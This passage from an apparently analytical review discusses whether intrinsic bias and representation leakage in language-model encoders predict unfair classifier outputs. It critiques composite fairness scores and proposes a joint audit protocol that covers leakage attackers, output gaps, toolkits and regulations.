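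Compression is clearly a better predictor of classifier bias than the association test, but for occupations it is useful mainly for predicting bias in a classifier with a new head. This may help explain why Shen and colleagues found so little correlation between leakage and output fairness on the same biographies, since they tested every classifier with its original head. The result for occupations is also weaker on a second encoder, DeBERTa, where R² rose only from 0.00 to 0.20.

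The coreference experiment favored a strong correlation because its probe measured the same stereotype that causes the errors. The probe predicted whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female, using the same test sentences on which the researchers measured output bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) followed the same procedure but measured the encoder and the outputs on different datasets, and R² fell to 0.025.

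Someone choosing a representation metric should therefore prefer extractability to an association test, and should measure it after fine-tuning, on the task's own inputs and at the vector the head receives. For an occupation classifier, this means testing for leakage from H on biographies instead of comparing "nurse" and "she" in unrelated sentences.

Later work on encoders supports this. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured compression in several versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They found that debiasing sometimes made an encoder's word predictions less stereotyped but made gender easier to extract from its vectors, which a developer who checked only the predictions would miss.

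### Generative models and CLIP

Two recent studies found more transfer from intrinsic to output bias, but both used models that generate text. Sivakumar and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral, which they adapted to a task by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. They used one metric throughout, the difference in how often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" and when it contains "she".

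Across 40 occupations, the correlation between this bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94. It was weaker for some other characteristics, with a minimum of 0.42 for nationality. A high correlation was likely because the model, the sentences and the metric stayed the same and only the prompt changed. The amount of bias can still change when the correlation is high. In the largest Llama model, a simple prompt reduced average bias from 22.0 to 9.9 percent, but the correlation remained high because the same occupations still leaned male or female.

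Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether reducing a model's intrinsic bias makes its decisions fairer. They asked Llama, Gemma and Phi models questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, and trained them to give "women" and "men" equal probability. The training cut the average gap between the two probabilities by 85 to 93 percent. They then used the models to predict income, employment and credit risk, either by fine-tuning them or freezing them and training a logistic regression on their vectors.

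With fine-tuning, 23 of 27 fairness measurements improved. The researchers report that the improvements are statistically significant overall, but most were small. The demographic-parity gap fell by a median of 0.8 percentage points with fine-tuning and 0.6 points with frozen models. For Llama on credit risk, the gap rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points. The researchers chose each model's training checkpoint by its accuracy on the test data, which makes small differences less reliable.

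The frozen models in this experiment work much like an encoder with a small head, so the results are somewhat relevant to encoder pipelines. They suggest that removing a stereotype can help, but even a very large reduction in intrinsic bias may barely change decisions.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on the encoders of 131 versions of CLIP and compared the scores with accuracy on 35 image tasks. They did not measure whether the models' predictions were fair, so the study can't show that intrinsic bias predicts unfair classification.

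A high association score can be hard to interpret because it can be a sign that an encoder has learned its training data well. In the study, more accurate models more strongly associated musical instruments with pleasantness and weapons with unpleasantness, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. The pretraining dataset significantly affected the scores, while architecture and model size did not.

### Why the studies disagree

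Mismatched metrics are the best-supported explanation. Matching the word lists strengthened the correlation for coreference in the 2024 reanalysis, and using different datasets removed it in *Choose Your Lenses*. WEAT measures general associations between words, while a classifier's gap depends on its inputs and the labels it predicts. But matching did not strengthen the correlation for hate speech, so some intrinsic biases may have little effect on some tasks.

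Part of the remaining mismatch between encoder and classifier bias arises because **fine-tuning overwrites the encoder**. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on biographies, compression fell from 10.1 to 4.1, so a test of the original encoder would have measured vectors that the classifier no longer used. Fine-tuning on coreference instead raised compression from about 1.0 to 2.0. The overwriting is incomplete, since the debiasing by Jin and colleagues lasted through a second round of training and RoBERTa kept its associations with identity terms.

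Overwriting is not the whole explanation, because intrinsic and output bias are not closely linked even when the encoder is frozen. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept their vectors frozen and still found no reliable correlation between the two. When Orgad and colleagues trained only a head on frozen RoBERTa vectors, dropping examples to balance the genders cut the mean gap from 11.0 to 5.8 points, although the encoder was the same.

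Noisy templates and word lists also weaken measured correlations. If half the variation in a score is random error, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.57. Ghate and colleagues reduced the variance of their text-only results by a third just by choosing words that people had rated for pleasantness. But random error can't explain why SEAT and the masked-word score moved in opposite directions after the same debiasing. The two tests appear to measure different properties of the encoder, so averaging over more templates would not make them agree.

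## Should a classification pipeline be evaluated at both levels?

Whether to evaluate at both levels depends mainly on who can use the vectors. If an organisation releases them to outsiders, it should use leakage to decide whether the release is acceptable. If the vectors stay inside one classifier with a fixed head, it should rely on output metrics and treat leakage only as background information. Most other pipelines need both measurements, reported separately, because a combined score can hide a serious failure at either level.

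### The case for measuring leakage too

An output metric describes one head at one threshold on one dataset, and that head may be only one part of a larger system. Chouldechova and Roth warn that fair components often combine into an unfair whole. Suppose two screening tools each accept half the women and half the men. If both accept the same women but choose among the men independently, half the women pass both stages but only a quarter of the men do. An audit of either tool alone would miss this gap. If both tools used only the same vector, and that vector were independent of gender, the combined decision would be independent of gender too.

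An evaluator can also measure leakage before anyone has chosen a task, for example when a custodian is about to publish vectors and has no predictions to check. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) points out that most fairness criteria assume a supervised task, so there is little guidance on auditing a representation without one. But a leakage figure, like an output gap, covers only one dataset. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* notes that an attacker's success depends on the evaluation data as well as the encoder.

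The most contested argument is that leakage can reveal a shortcut before the shortcut harms anyone. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested recommender systems built on six families of language models. They varied the user's gender, age or race and measured how far the recommendations and the hidden vectors shifted. Their measure of agreement between the two shifts rarely exceeded 0.22. Some users' recommendations stayed stable while their hidden vectors shifted a lot, and an audit of outputs cannot detect those hidden shifts.

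Tripathy and Buckmann go further and recommend testing both levels before a model makes high-stakes decisions. Their mortgage model treated Black-associated and white-associated names almost equally, but a second language model could rewrite the prompt until the mortgage model disadvantaged the Black-associated names, even though the prompt never asked for biased decisions. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer also made the model consistently biased. Fair behaviour can therefore be fragile, but these attacks do not show that leakage predicts the fragility, because the names were in the input and fine-tuning might have taught any model to use them. Comparing models that leak by different amounts would test this better.

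For encoders, the best evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that the ease of extracting gender from biographies predicted unfairness much better with a new head than with the original one. Leakage is therefore more useful for predicting unfairness in the next head than for describing the current one. It is still a crude predictor, since nearly every unedited encoder leaks. An engineer planning a new head should also check how strongly S is associated with the new label, since Kim and colleagues found that heads rely more on strongly associated attributes.

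### Objections and replies

The 2026 invariance study argues that recovering a group from a vector does not by itself explain unfair decisions. A vector can contain only features that the task needs and still reveal the group, because symptoms or disease rates differ between groups. Vassøy et al. also consider leakage a poor way to compare models. The joint measurements support both positions when the concern is the decisions of an existing head. He et al. measure leakage for a different reason. If a vector reveals that a patient had a chest tube, the disclosure itself is the harm, and no output metric detects it.

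A leakage score also counts against methods such as Gate, which are fair because they use S. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 comparison by ignoring leakage when they chose each method's settings. The bad score would be justified, however, if an organisation shared Gate's vectors, because recipients could work out everyone's group from them.

Many organisations lack labels for S, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *fairlib*, which describes their fairness toolkit. Output metrics and leakage tests both require these labels, but leakage tests require more, because the attacker must be trained as well as tested. A few extra labels can be enough when an attribute is easy to recover, as gender was for Leteno and colleagues. When the attribute is harder to recover, an attacker trained on few examples will understate the leakage.

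Another objection is that a low score can falsely reassure people, as it would have with He and colleagues' chest X-rays. Stronger attackers reduce this risk but cannot remove it. It is therefore sensible to use the test only to stop releases with high scores, because a low score cannot certify that the vectors are safe.

Pressure to lower leakage can also make a classifier worse. On the Adult data in the 2026 invariance study, full removal widened the equalized-odds gap and lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79. Lu and colleagues reduced the hidden shift in their recommenders by up to eight times, and the recommendations became less stable. This does not always happen, since Askari and Golnari narrowed an age gap by erasing demographics. Teams can measure leakage without minimising it, but they tend to optimise the numbers they report, so a closed classifier should have no leakage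 target.

### One score for both levels

Some researchers combine the two levels in a single number. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, used this formula:

Tradeoff = ½ N(accuracy) + ¼ N(1 − GAP) + ⅛ N(1 − leakage from H) + ⅛ N(1 − leakage from the head's scores)

GAP again summarises the differences in true positive rates. N divides each value by the best value among the compared models, so the highest possible total is 1.

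Two models can have the same acceptance rates and overall accuracy but differ in how accurately they classify each group. For example, two hypothetical models select qualified applicants from 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group is qualified. The first model accepts 80 qualified and 20 unqualified people from each group. The second accepts 65 qualified and 35 unqualified women, but 95 qualified and 5 unqualified men. Both models accept 100 people from each group and are right 80 percent of the time overall.

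| | Fair but leaky | Contribution | Clean but unfair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 0.500 | 80% | 0.500 |
| GAP | 0 points | 0.250 | 30 points | 0.175 |
| Attacker on H | 80% | 0.050 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Attacker on the head's scores | 50% | 0.125 | 50% | 0.125 |
| Total | | 0.925 | | 0.925 |

The second model's vectors reveal nothing about gender, yet it wrongly rejects 35 qualified women and 5 qualified men. An employer should prefer the first model, while someone who plans to publish the vectors might prefer the second. The formula ranks the two models equally for both purposes. If the attacker on the first model's vectors reached 85 percent, the formula would rank the second model higher, despite its unfair rejections.

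The published results on Bias in Bios have the same problem. The plain BERT classifier scored 0.76 and the contrastive method scored 0.93, the highest of the five models. But the contrastive method was slightly less accurate (81.7 against 82.2 percent) and had a slightly larger GAP (16.8 against 16.7 points). Its higher score came entirely from lower leakage. Another version of the method was only 56.6 percent accurate but still scored 0.84, higher than the plain classifier.

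The total is also more sensitive to leakage than to GAP, even though the weights look balanced. GAP ranged from 7.4 to 16.8 points across the five models, which changed the total by only about 0.03, while leakage changed it by up to 0.22. Dividing by the best value stretched the differences in leakage much more because 1 − leakage was close to zero for the leakiest model, while 1 − GAP was above 0.8 for every model.

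A composite score also has the weaknesses of the attacker used to compute it. In 2021 the researchers used a linear attacker, which recovered dialect from INLP's tweet vectors with 68.2 percent accuracy. In their 2022 experiments, which had different settings, a neural-network attacker reached 86.7 percent. The same five researchers had stopped using the composite score by then.

Setting limits is a better way to choose between models. *FairLib* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes constrained selection, in which a developer sets minimum levels of accuracy and output fairness and then picks the best model that meets them. Developers can also set a maximum for leakage. With a maximum GAP of 10 points and a maximum attacker accuracy of 60 percent, both invented models fail, and the developer can see why each one does.

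### Which measurement should decide

| Deployment | Should decide | Only informs |
|---|---|---|
| Closed classifier whose vectors never leave | Output gaps in the final decisions | Leakage, as a sign of what a future head could use |
| Frozen encoder serving many heads | Output gaps for each head | Leakage, together with the association between S and each task's label |
| Vectors released to outsiders | Leakage under the strongest available attackers | Output gaps of a few typical heads |
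| Head that engineers often retrain | Output gaps, measured again after each retraining | Leakage, together with the association between S and the new labels |

The second row is debatable because one check of a shared encoder would save a lot of work, as Pouget and colleagues point out, but the tested attackers' scores cannot guarantee parity for every head, let alone equalized odds. Leakage is more useful here for setting priorities. A team with 40 heads and time to audit ten could start with the tasks whose labels are most strongly associated with S. If the encoder's owner cannot see the heads, it can train its own on a range of likely tasks.

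Released vectors should be judged by conditional leakage if the recipients are entitled to know the task label, and by overall leakage if they are not. The recipients remain responsible for the fairness of any head they train.

Some pipelines should be evaluated at both levels. A hospital that runs a diagnostic classifier and also publishes its vectors has to pass both tests, because equal error rates do not make up for vectors that disclose patients' treatment history.

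### A joint protocol

1. Name the harm and who could cause it. An unequal hiring decision and an outsider's inference about a patient need different tests.

2. Choose the output criterion, the decision threshold and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results.

3. Split the data by person, with separate sets for training the classifier, choosing the threshold, training the attackers and final testing. The 2026 invariance study reserved 10 percent of each tabular dataset for training attackers and 20 percent for testing. Anyone testing an erasure method for release should also fit it without the test people.

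4. Report each group's rates and the gap between groups, with confidence intervals that resample people, not images. Askari and Golnari did this with 500 resamples of patients. Suppose each patient has four images and the classifier gets all four right or all four wrong. Treating the images as independent would make the interval half as wide as it should be. To claim that a gap is negligible, the whole interval has to fit inside the margin from step 2.

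5. Run linear and nonlinear attackers on all the test people, then within each label group. Report the groups separately as well as their average, because He and colleagues warn that an average can hide a leak in one of them. If an attacker's AUROC is 0.5 among healthy patients and 0.9 among ill ones, and the healthy group has 90 percent of the weight, the average is only 0.54.

6. Retest when something changes. A new head on the same vectors and people needs new output measurements, but overall leakage stays the same. A new task also needs new attacks within label groups, because the labels are different. A new encoder or population requires the whole evaluation again.

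7. Report the two levels separately, and describe the attackers and the amount of data they trained on. Askari and Golnari reach a similar conclusion about fairness and membership inference, which they recommend auditing separately.

### What toolkits and audit rules ask for

FairLib comes closest to supporting this protocol. In the May 2022 preprint, it computed fairness only from confusion matrices, which count how often each true label received each prediction. The version published that December can also estimate leakage from any layer, using linear or neural-network attackers. By default, it still selects models by DTO and does not take leakage into account.

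Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, focuses on outputs. Its version 0.8 guide, *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, advises users to consider combinations of groups, such as Black women, and to define metrics that quantify the harm. Fairlearn defines these metrics over the input features, the protected attribute and the true label, so users can complete the assessment without examining internal vectors. The guide also warns that dividing a continuous characteristic, such as the melanin in a person's skin, into groups can obscure unfairness. The same caution applies to the labels that an attacker learns to predict.

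Audit rules for decisions also focus on outputs. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, and does not have to test for leakage. In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann described output-based audits as the current standard and considered them inadequate for financial services. Both work at the Bank of England, but the view is their own.

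Privacy guidance comes closer to requiring a leakage test. Under the European Data Protection Board's criteria for anonymity, a company that wants to publish vectors as anonymous data may have to test what attackers can infer from them, even if its fairness audit covers only the classifier's decisions.
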